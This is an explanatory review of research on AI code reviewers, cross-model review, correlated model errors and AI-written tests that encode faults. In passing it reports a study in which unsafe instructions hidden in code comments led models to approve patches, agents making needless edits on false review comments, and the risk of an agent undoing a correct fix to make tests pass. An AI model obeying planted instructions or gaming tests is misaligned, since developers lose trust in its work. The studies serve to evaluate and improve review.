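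The results from Dong and from Shen and colleagues are therefore the better guide for a team that already runs tests. Farrag's experiment shows only that current models can follow a short program and spot a mistake in it. None of the three studies used a random sample of a working team's changes.

False flags take up the programmer's time, which is probably worth far more than the average of 12 cents that Shen and colleagues paid for a high-effort review by Opus. When the author is a coding agent, false flags can also introduce faults into correct code, especially if no person reads the comments before the agent acts on them. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), GitHub's Copilot reviewed five changes that had no defects, and two Claude models then acted on its comments. Each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. Farrag ran the fixes that reviewers had proposed for programs with no known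 fault, and 35 of 121 either broke the program or did not run.

### Do AI reviewers find what people miss?

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained critic models to find faults in AI-written code. According to Dong, the critics caught more faults than unaided people did but also reported some that did not exist. Those models are long out of date, but the 2026 results show the same trade-off between catching more real faults and reporting more false ones.

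Human reviewers do much more than look for faults. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. In the GitHub conversations Zhong and colleagues examined, more than 95% of AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge about the project. Comparing fault detection therefore covers only part of what a team would lose by dropping human review.

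*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started from later bug reports and traced 174 bugs in large Python projects back to the changes that introduced them. The projects had merged these changes after plenty of discussion, so people had missed the bugs. GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs when it read each change once, and 33% with an extra round of searching for missed bugs. The smaller GPT-5-mini found 18% and 28%. The models may have seen some of the bug reports in training, so the true rates could be lower, but newer models may do better.

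GPT-5.2 made about eight comments per change in a single reading, and fewer than 4% of them identified the known bug. A model acting as judge rated 84% of all the comments as useful, either because they identified the bug or because they made another valid suggestion. The extra round of searching found more bugs but lowered the share of useful comments to 66%.

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers find what human reviewers caught. They turned 234 human review comments into tests that failed on the original change and passed once someone had addressed the comment. Four AI tools reviewed the same changes, and a coding agent revised the code according to each tool's comments. The revised code passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, depending on the tool. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one tool's comments led to code that passed.

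These scores don't show that people are better reviewers. The benchmark used the human comments as its answer key, so people scored 100% by definition, and AI tools got no credit for finding real faults that people had missed. When the researchers read 92 of the AI comments, they judged 84% to be useful.

AI reviewers found roughly a fifth to a third of the bugs that people had let through, and about the same share of the problems that people had raised. The studies used different tools and different kinds of problem, so the similarity is probably a coincidence. Still, the results suggest that people and AI tend to notice different things, and that a team using both would catch more, but only if the people still search the code themselves. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review mostly commented on the places the AI had already flagged.

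*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In the ordinary course of work, people and AI had both reviewed 139 changes in which AI wrote the instruction file. In 109 of these, a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed. This figure leaves out what people missed, so it can't show which reviewer found more. Instruction files are also prose and can't be checked by running them, so AI reviewers may do better on code.

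Security flaws that AI finds in released software are stronger evidence that it catches things people miss, because each flaw got past whatever review and testing the software's makers did. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume.

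These searches don't give a recall figure, since nobody knows how many flaws they missed. They are also easier than reviewing changes in one respect, because a model searching old code can look anywhere and report only its best findings, while a reviewer has to judge every change.

Flaws that an AI finds can also go unfixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers in a critical review, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Some of the reports may be too recent for anyone to have dealt with them, but somebody still has to read thousands of them, decide which matter and write the fixes.

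### Why benchmarks disagree

Published recall figures for AI code reviewers vary widely. Yang and colleagues contrast Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where recall was 20% to 32%, with another in which the strongest tool scored 73% to 77%. They also warn that vendors' benchmarks can be self-serving. Even without that bias, researchers could get very different figures for the same tool.

An AI reviewer's score depends heavily on what the answer key contains. The key may hold planted faults, comments that people made or bugs that users later reported, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. The score also depends on the rule for deciding whether a comment matches the key. In one change that Zhang and colleagues describe, a human reviewer objected that a database field could run out of space and asked for a field type with no length limit. Claude Code warned about the same limit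 but suggested raising it from 200 characters to 400. A language model acting as judge counted the two comments as raising the same concern. The benchmark's test checked for the unlimited field, so it counted Claude Code's comment as a miss.

Both scores are defensible, because the warning would have alerted a programmer to the problem but the suggested fix would only have postponed it. A vendor's headline figure is of little use to a buyer without both the scoring rule that produced it and the false rejection rate from the same test.

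### Which faults escape

AI reviewers are best at catching errors that they can recognise from a few lines of code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted a textbook mistake in each of five functions, such as forgetting that most century years are not leap years. Claude caught all five in every run. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, AI review tools also did comparatively well at catching incorrect behaviour and unusual inputs that crash a program. An AI reviewer would very probably notice if the online shop's code gave the discount only to orders above £50 when the specification said "£50 or more".

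AI reviewers do worse when judging a change depends on other parts of the project. The four tools in Zhang and colleagues' study passed only 8% to 27% of the tests based on human comments about maintainability, which often depend on a project's own conventions. The pass rate was also low for comments about design. Pereira and colleagues attribute some of the bugs their reviewers missed to errors that span several files. Their reviewers saw only the change itself. Neither study reports recall separately for faults that span files, so it isn't clear how much worse AI reviewers are at catching them, or how much access to the whole codebase would help.

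Missing behaviour is even harder to catch, because there is no faulty line to point to. In Yang and colleagues' study, omissions made up 24.6% of the concerns that people raised and 5.4% of those that AI reviewers raised. When three AI tools reviewed the changes from scratch with access to the full repositories, the best found only 27 of the 648 omissions that people had identified. These figures are for instruction files, and recall on code may well be higher. But Dong's result also suggests that AI reviewers tend to overlook omissions, since recall doubled when the reviewer was explicitly told to look for what the tests left out.

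Detection is least predictable for faults that break business rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* planted faults that broke an unstated business convention, and the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. The shop's delivery rule is also such a convention, though a reviewer might guess it because many shops work the same way.

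## Is a different model a more independent reviewer?

A team whose AI reviewer misses too many faults can add a second reviewer. People often suggest using another company's model, but on GitHub most of the detected AI reviews of agents' changes come from the same product that wrote the change. How much a different model helps depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first reviewer.

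### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose the first reviewer misses a fault with probability m₁ and the second with probability m₂. The probability that both miss it is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are independent. The second term adjusts for any correlation between their misses. Each reviewer scores 1 for a fault it misses and 0 for a fault it catches. The square root is the product of the two scores' standard deviations, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores. If ρ is 0, knowing that one reviewer missed a fault doesn't help predict whether the other did. If both reviewers miss exactly the same faults, ρ is 1.

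If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, the share of faults missed by both is 9% at ρ = 0, 19.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. The same formula covers an author and a single reviewer if m₁ is the chance that the author makes a mistake and m₂ is the chance that the reviewer would overlook it.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers share no training or habits, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all faults. Both reviewers miss the same fault in 1% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.19. So even a very different second model is unlikely to bring ρ down to zero.

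A better reviewer can also make up for a less independent one. If the first reviewer misses 30% of faults, adding a second that misses 20%, with ρ = 0.5, leaves about 15% undetected. Adding an independent reviewer that misses half of all faults also leaves 15%. An experiment that reports only the combined result can't distinguish these cases, which is the main difficulty with the evidence on cross-model review.

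### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Builders of safety-critical systems liked the idea. For example, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs. The reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently.

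*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

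Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may remove one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the faults that reach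 a second reviewer after testing are disproportionately ones that both reviewers will miss.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper claimed less than some critics feared. It says the result applies to one program and does not mean that multiple versions are useless, only that the usual calculation may overstate how much they help.

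*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Each of 23 models attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

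Using a different agent did not reliably produce different mistakes. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent. The specification is decades old, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions. Failures may overlap less on a company's private code.

A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the one that programs shared, so the groups of three that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, roughly as many as a typical faulty program on its own.

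Using several models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then simulated votes among the solutions. Votes with all five voters from one model gave 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 44% when the voters came from at least two models. Most of the twelve models were small or old, and the study concerns writing code, not reviewing it. A model that misunderstands a rule while writing code will probably also accept code with the same misunderstanding, but neither experiment tested this.

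### How often language models share wrong answers

Multiple-choice exams provide much larger samples. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing would give 33%. On the second, whose questions have more options, they agreed 42% of the time, where guessing would give about 13%.

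Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design or a similar size. After allowing for these factors, more accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers. Waiting for better models may therefore not solve the problem. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more similar, even between leading models from rival companies.

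Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the others' answers without an answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. An AI reviewer may make both errors if it judges a change by comparing it with its own solution.

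Some of the agreement between models comes from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested got "wrong". On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer because the test itself was flawed. Such questions are probably too rare to explain the overall result, but they inflate it, much as errors in the answer key inflated false rejections in Farrag's benchmark.

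The agreement rates also aren't values of ρ, because they cover only cases where both models are wrong, and ρ depends on how often that happens. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports ρ directly for nine models that labelled pairs of sentences. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

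With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. This figure is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation, so it cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many judges are added. If the same correlation applied to two code reviewers who each miss 30% of faults, both would miss about 17% of faults. That is better than the 30% a single reviewer would miss, but roughly twice the 9% that two independent reviewers would both miss.

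### Claude and Codex review each other's code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested the arrangement that developers use. They gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. Each model wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. They compared these four pairings of writer and reviewer with each model's unreviewed solutions.

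The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It returned either the draft unchanged or a revised program. In the table, a fix means that the draft failed the hidden tests and the returned program passed them, and a regression means the reverse.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
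| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

Claude's review of Codex's drafts produced a net gain of 21 tasks, but Codex gained a net 15 by reviewing its own drafts, so most of the improvement didn't require a different model. The difference of six tasks may be partly chance. It may also reflect Claude's greater skill at these problems, since without any review Claude solved 23 more of them than Codex did.

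The opposite pairing, with Codex reviewing Claude's drafts, shows that a different model can make the code worse. Codex fixed three of Claude's ten failing drafts, as many as Claude fixed itself, but broke 13 of the 106 that worked. In one case it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed. The overall drop is only narrowly statistically significant, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

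Some of the fixes had nothing to do with logic. In one of Codex's drafts, the program was wrapped in formatting marks that the grading software couldn't read. Claude's fix was to remove them, which a few lines of ordinary code could also have done. Xiang and colleagues inspected a handful of cases, including this one, but don't report how many of the 26 fixes were to formatting. Without that count, the gain of 18 percentage points is an upper estimate of how much Claude's review improved the reasoning in these drafts.

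The reviewers were also not allowed to run code. With a few tests to run, a reviewer could have noticed that some of its rewrites no longer worked, and it might also have found more of the original faults. The results therefore apply more to a reviewer that only reads the change than to a coding agent that can experiment with it.

For a team that is free to choose, the cheapest good option in the table is Claude without a reviewer. It passed slightly more tasks than Codex with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost.

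### One model twice, or two models once

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by keeping the number of reviews equal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude itself and three outside models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

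One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 (42.7%).

Song measured the overlap between the reviewers' findings with the Jaccard index, which is the number of errors both reviewers found divided by the number at least one found. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the index is 35/85, or 41%. The index for two fresh sessions of Claude averaged 52% across the experiment, so changing the model made the findings more varied.

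The Jaccard index ignores the errors that both reviewers missed, which matter most to a team. There were 65 such errors, compared with about 54 expected from independent reviewers with the same individual scores. Putting these figures into the formula gives a ρ of about 0.31. Claude and GPT-5.4 were thus more independent than the typical pair of judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, though the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

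More varied findings only partly explain the higher score. GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer, finding 64 errors (42.7%) in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts where all the sessions worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4 percentage points that could easily be chance.

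The records of Claude's reviews are also weak. They came from an earlier study in which another AI session copied the results into files without keeping the raw output. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song threw out one run of self-reviews after finding that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining runs may be genuine, but nobody can check them.

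Claude's fresh reviews also varied, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. The 56.7% figure uses the best of these. Depending on the runs chosen, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of errors, and two Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pair therefore has an advantage whichever runs are chosen, although a scoring problem could still explain some of it. Two-thirds of Claude's reviews in the best run were in English, and the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings.

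Only a third of the artifacts were code, and the outside model's advantage mostly disappeared on those. GPT-5.4 found 40% of the errors in code when it also saw the original request, and Claude found 37% without the request. But 47% of Claude's findings matched a planted error, compared with 36% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. A software team should therefore expect a smaller benefit from cross-model review than the study found overall.

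### Fresh context, different model or better model

A second model may improve a change for at least three reasons. It may review the code in a new conversation, without the context of the one in which the author wrote it, it may miss different faults than the author does, or it may be better at finding faults. In the experiments by Xiang and colleagues and by Song, the outside reviewer differs from the author in more than one of these ways.

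The clearest evidence about fresh context comes from *Self-Attribution Bias*, by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026). They asked models to write patches for real bug reports and to rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The models gave some ratings in the conversation where they had written the patch, and others in a new conversation where the same patch was presented as a user's submission.

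In a new conversation, a correct patch got a higher rating than an incorrect one in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The models mostly overrated their incorrect patches. (The 99% is far better than reviewers managed on the Django changes that Shen and colleagues studied, so the bad patches here were probably easy to spot.)

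Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference if the patch was in a new conversation. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. In a related test, Khullar and colleagues hid unsafe instructions in the code's comments and selected the patches that followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch in the same conversation where it had written it.

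In Song's data, a fresh session helped much less. Claude found 27% of the errors in new sessions and 28% in the original one. It raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the new sessions, but the overall difference was not significant. However, Claude also couldn't see the original request in the new sessions, which may have cancelled out the benefit of a fresh start. Since opening a new session takes almost no effort, a team that uses the same model to write and review should do so anyway.

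Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the effect of using a different model by keeping the reviewer the same and varying whose work it reviewed. Using 37 models with publicly available weights, they had models check their own answers, answers from related models and answers from unrelated ones. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set of answers.

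Checking helped most when a model reviewed answers from unrelated models and least when it reviewed its own. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models. This supports the idea of shared blind spots. The reviewer's skill can't explain the difference, because the same model reviewed both its own answers and those of other models.

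The errors themselves may still explain some of it, because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder for any reviewer to spot than a weak model's. Many newer models also check their work while they solve a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers by one family, Qwen3, and in only 1–2% of those by two older families. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude's self-review achieved nothing because Claude had already checked its work while drafting, as it took more than twice as long as Codex to write each draft. Lu and colleagues used tasks in maths, logic and general knowledge, so their result may not carry over to code.

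A reviewer's capability seems to matter at least as much as its difference from the model that wrote the code. When Claude and Codex reviewed each other's work, the overlap in their blind spots was presumably the same in both directions, yet one review raised the pass rate and the other lowered it. In Song's experiment, the weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 20% to 24% of the errors, fewer than Claude found in its own work. Dong's test of a reviewer from the same vendor as the model that wrote the code can't show which matters more either, because that reviewer blocked fewer programs of every kind.

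A cleaner experiment would have several models of similar ability review their own and each other's code, and would separately vary whether the review happens in the session where the code was written or in a new one. Until someone runs it, the best reading is that a different model offers some extra independence, but not enough to justify using a noticeably weaker reviewer.

### Do models favour their own code?

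People sometimes attribute poor self-review to a model's bias toward its own work. This is a separate problem from shared blind spots. An unbiased model could still miss a fault in its own code because it misunderstands the same rule it misunderstood when it wrote the code.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026, *Style, Not Self*) tested whether models favour their own code by showing them two solutions to a short Python exercise and asking which was better, without saying who had written them. A model may often pick its own solution because that solution is better, so they compared its choices with those of other judges who saw the same pairs.

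Barkhordar and Thapa tested four pairs of models and found a clear sign of self-preference in only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini, as a neutral judge, picked Claude's 63% of the time. But Claude nearly always includes written explanations in its code, and it also preferred solutions with such explanations when neither solution was its own. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and explanations and replaced the variable names with generic ones, the self-preference disappeared.

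The models were also poor at recognizing their own code. When shown one solution and asked whether they had written it, they scored between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5 never identified a solution as its own. When asked which of two solutions was theirs, most models tended to pick the longer one. Most of the models were small or older, and the programs were only a few lines long, so a current model reviewing a large change might do better.

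If style is the main cause of the bias, using a model from another company as the reviewer may not help, because it could also favor neat, well-explained code. Removing comments before the review might reduce the bias, but it would also remove information that a reviewer needs.

Differences in strictness can also look like favouritism. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents score 117 AI-written research papers, including their own. Codex was the strictest reviewer of every author's papers and Kimi Code the most lenient, and their scores differed by 2.8 points on average. However, Kimi Code did not rank its own papers first. A team that sees a model approve most of its own changes should therefore check how often it approves changes by others.

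### When a second reviewer does harm

A second reviewer that rewrites code is more likely to do harm as the first drafts get better, because they have fewer faults to fix and more working code to break.

In the table from Xiang and colleagues, Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failing drafts (79%) and broke 5 of the 83 working ones (6%). At those rates, its review repairs more drafts than it breaks only if fewer than about 93% of drafts are correct to begin with. The limit is probably lower in practice, because the faults that remain in very good drafts are harder to repair. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether the draft needs any change before it writes anything. A team can also run its tests on both versions and keep the original if only the rewrite fails.

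If a team sends a change back whenever either of two reviewers objects, more independent reviewers will catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer rejects 10% of correct changes. The team will send back 10% of correct changes if the reviewers always reject the same ones, and 19% if their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both to object would cut false alarms to 1% for unrelated reviewers, but if each catches 70% of faults, the team would then catch only 49%.

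An outside model may also object to things it doesn't know about. Song attributed roughly 9% of the outside models' false alarms, based on a keyword classification, to the reviewer's own background. In most of these, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. A team that pairs a new coding agent with an older reviewer can therefore expect some complaints about libraries released after the reviewer's training ended.

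## Can tests written by AI find faults in code written by AI?

Tests run the code, so they might catch faults that reviewers miss by only reading it. But a test is reliable only if its expected output is correct. A model that writes tests for finished code often takes the expected output from that code, so the tests can pass even when the code is wrong.

### How a test records a fault as correct

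Suppose the online shop also offers a 10% discount on orders of 100 units or more. A coding agent writes the condition as "more than 100 units". This code handles every order correctly except one of exactly 100 units, which should get the discount but doesn't.

A model then writes tests for the change. It picks orders of 99, 100 and 101 units, which is sensible because mistakes are common at the edge of a rule. It has only the code to work from, so it bases the expected prices on the code's condition, with no discount at 99 or 100 units and 10% off at 101. All three tests pass, and the team merges them along with the change.

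The test at 100 units is a fault-enforcing test, meaning it passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody corrects the code. If a customer complains months later and a programmer changes the condition to "100 or more", the test fails. The programmer then has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong, and the test's name, "no discount at 100 units", suggests that somebody chose the rule on purpose. A coding agent told to make all the tests pass might undo the correction.

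The careful choice of inputs made this fault harder to fix. Tests at 50 and 200 units would not have caught it, but they wouldn't have interfered with a fix.

A generated test falls into one of four classes, depending on what it does on the faulty code and on the corrected code:

| Class | On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 10% off at 100 units |
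| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | No discount at 100 units |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 10% off at 200 units |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 20% off at 200 units |

### How often generated tests enforce faults

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) counted the tests in each class, using 145 past changes to three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They then planted faults through mutation testing, in which a tool makes small edits to working code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and checks whether the tests fail. Each edited version is called a mutant.

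The researchers kept only mutants that passed the project's own tests, since a team would probably have merged those. A model also had to be able to write a test that exposed the mutant when it saw both the faulty and the correct code. For each remaining mutant, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code before the change and the faulty code after it, but never the correct version. It wrote a test, ran it, and could revise it over up to six turns until the test passed and covered the changed lines.

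| Share of generated tests | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

There were between 3.5 and 6.5 enforcing tests for every revealing one. In 92 of the 145 changes, at least one planted fault led to an enforcing test.

The rule for accepting tests has a large effect on these figures. Test generators of this kind accept a test only if it passes on the code they were given, so an accepted test can't reveal a fault in that code. The revealing tests in the table were still failing when the model ran out of turns. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for the experiment, but an ordinary tool would have discarded them. Of the tests such a tool would have delivered, between 11% (Qiskit) and 29% (pandas) enforced the fault.

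The rule makes sense because most failing tests are themselves wrong. Across the projects, a developer who looked into every failing test would have found a real fault in only 11% to 14% of them.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) is a better guide to what happens without an acceptance rule. In the study, 11 models wrote tests, without running them, for 318 Java methods with real bugs, each in a faulty and a fixed version. When the models saw the faulty version, 3.8% of their tests enforced the bug and 3.0% revealed it. When they saw the fixed version, 0.5% enforced it and 8.5% revealed it. Only the code in the prompt had changed, so the faulty code was misleading the models.

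Without the rule, enforcing tests still outnumbered revealing ones, but only by about 1.3 to one. This suggests that the rule accounts for much of the larger gap that Charoosaei and colleagues found, although the two studies also differ in programming language, models and type of fault.

More capable models may not solve the problem. Among the models Zhao and colleagues studied, those that wrote a larger share of revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of enforcing tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72). A model that follows code more accurately also builds more of its mistakes into the tests. The models studied were from 2025, though, and newer ones may be better at noticing that code looks wrong.

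Some enforcing tests should be easy for a person to spot. In one SciPy change, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call crashed, and the generated test treated the crash as correct. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests expected an error. A programmer who read such a test would probably ask why normal use should produce an error. But even without these tests, Charoosaei and colleagues found at least 2.6 enforcing tests for every revealing one.

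### What happens to the wrong tests later

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed 2,480 enforcing tests through as many as 49 later changes to each project. By the end, 83% to 91% still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others no longer did because someone had rewritten the faulty code for other reasons. Only seven tests began to detect their fault, after later changes made the faulty code crash.

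This persistence is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers put the same fault back into each later version of the code, left the test unchanged, and had nobody looking for the fault. The result shows that ordinary development seldom gets rid of these tests by accident, but not how long one would last after a customer complained about the fault.

The projects' own tests offered little protection. At some later point they would have caught 36% of the enforced faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In a deliberately harsh simulation, the researchers let faults accumulate in one codebase, in some runs to more than 20 at once. The faults rarely interfered with one another's tests.

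The experiment's two main limits are that it used artificial faults and only one small model. Charoosaei and colleagues say that many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. They also suspect that a larger model, being better at following instructions, might write even more enforcing tests, but they didn't try one.

### Triggering a fault and detecting it

To find a fault, a test needs an input that makes the faulty code behave differently from correct code, which is called triggering the fault. It also needs the right expected output, or it won't detect the fault it has triggered. An order of exactly 100 units triggers the discount fault whatever the expected output is, but the test detects the fault only if its expected output includes the 10% discount.

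*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately, on faults that models had made themselves. Five models wrote 233,300 solutions to short Python tasks, half of them from task descriptions that were deliberately ambiguous or incomplete. The researchers compared the solutions with reference solutions and found that 73,785 were faulty. They discarded faults that more than a quarter of the available tests triggered, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

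They then generated tests for these programs and assembled them into suites that aimed for one of three things: statement coverage, the share of lines that the tests run; branch coverage, which also requires tests to take both sides of each decision in the code; or a high mutation score, the share of mutants that the tests detect. On average, the suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. About 19 in 20 of the triggered faults went unnoticed because the expected output was wrong or too vague.

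The three ways of choosing tests gave similar results. The weak point was the expected outputs, whereas higher coverage supplies more inputs. A team that demands higher coverage after tests miss faults is therefore probably working on the wrong problem.

The figure of 1% to 2% applies only to hard faults, so it greatly understates how good such tests are at finding faults in general. It isn't clear by how much, because Hamidi and colleagues defined an easy fault as one that many tests trigger, and they don't report how many easy faults the tests would also have detected.

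### Taking expected outputs from somewhere else

If the code is a bad source of expected outputs, an alternative is the description of what the code should do. Hamidi and colleagues tried this by giving a model test inputs that triggered a fault and asking it to work out the right output from the task description, without seeing the code.

For suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, GPT-5-mini on one set of tasks, detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. For suites chosen by coverage, detection didn't change. The paper attributes this to the new oracles leaving the inputs unchanged, but the inputs were also unchanged in the suites that improved, so the difference may come from how the researchers ran the comparison.

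Even the best result is disappointing, because the model already had an input that triggered the fault and only needed to supply the correct output. One likely reason is that models introduced these faults, and a model may misread the description again when it writes the test. The planted faults in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment didn't come from misreading a description, so a test-writer with a good description might detect them more often.

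Many changes come with no useful description. For these, Zhao and colleagues had the model read the code and describe what it was probably meant to do. A model then wrote tests from the description without seeing how the method worked. The share of revealing tests rose from 3.0% to 4.5%, and the share of enforcing tests fell from 3.8% to 2.7%. On average, the models' tests revealed the bug in 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45.

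This can work because a method's name and surrounding code often indicate its purpose. One of the bugs was in a Java method for checking whether two pieces of text are equal. The faulty version treated them as different if the program stored them in different formats. A model that saw this code wrote a test with the wrong expected answer, but the description left out the faulty behavior, and the test based on the description exposed the bug.

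Hiding the code was essential. When the model saw both the description and the code, 3.2% of its tests revealed the bug and 3.8% enforced it, almost the same as when it saw only the code. Telling a model to "follow the specification" may therefore achieve little if it can still read the code.

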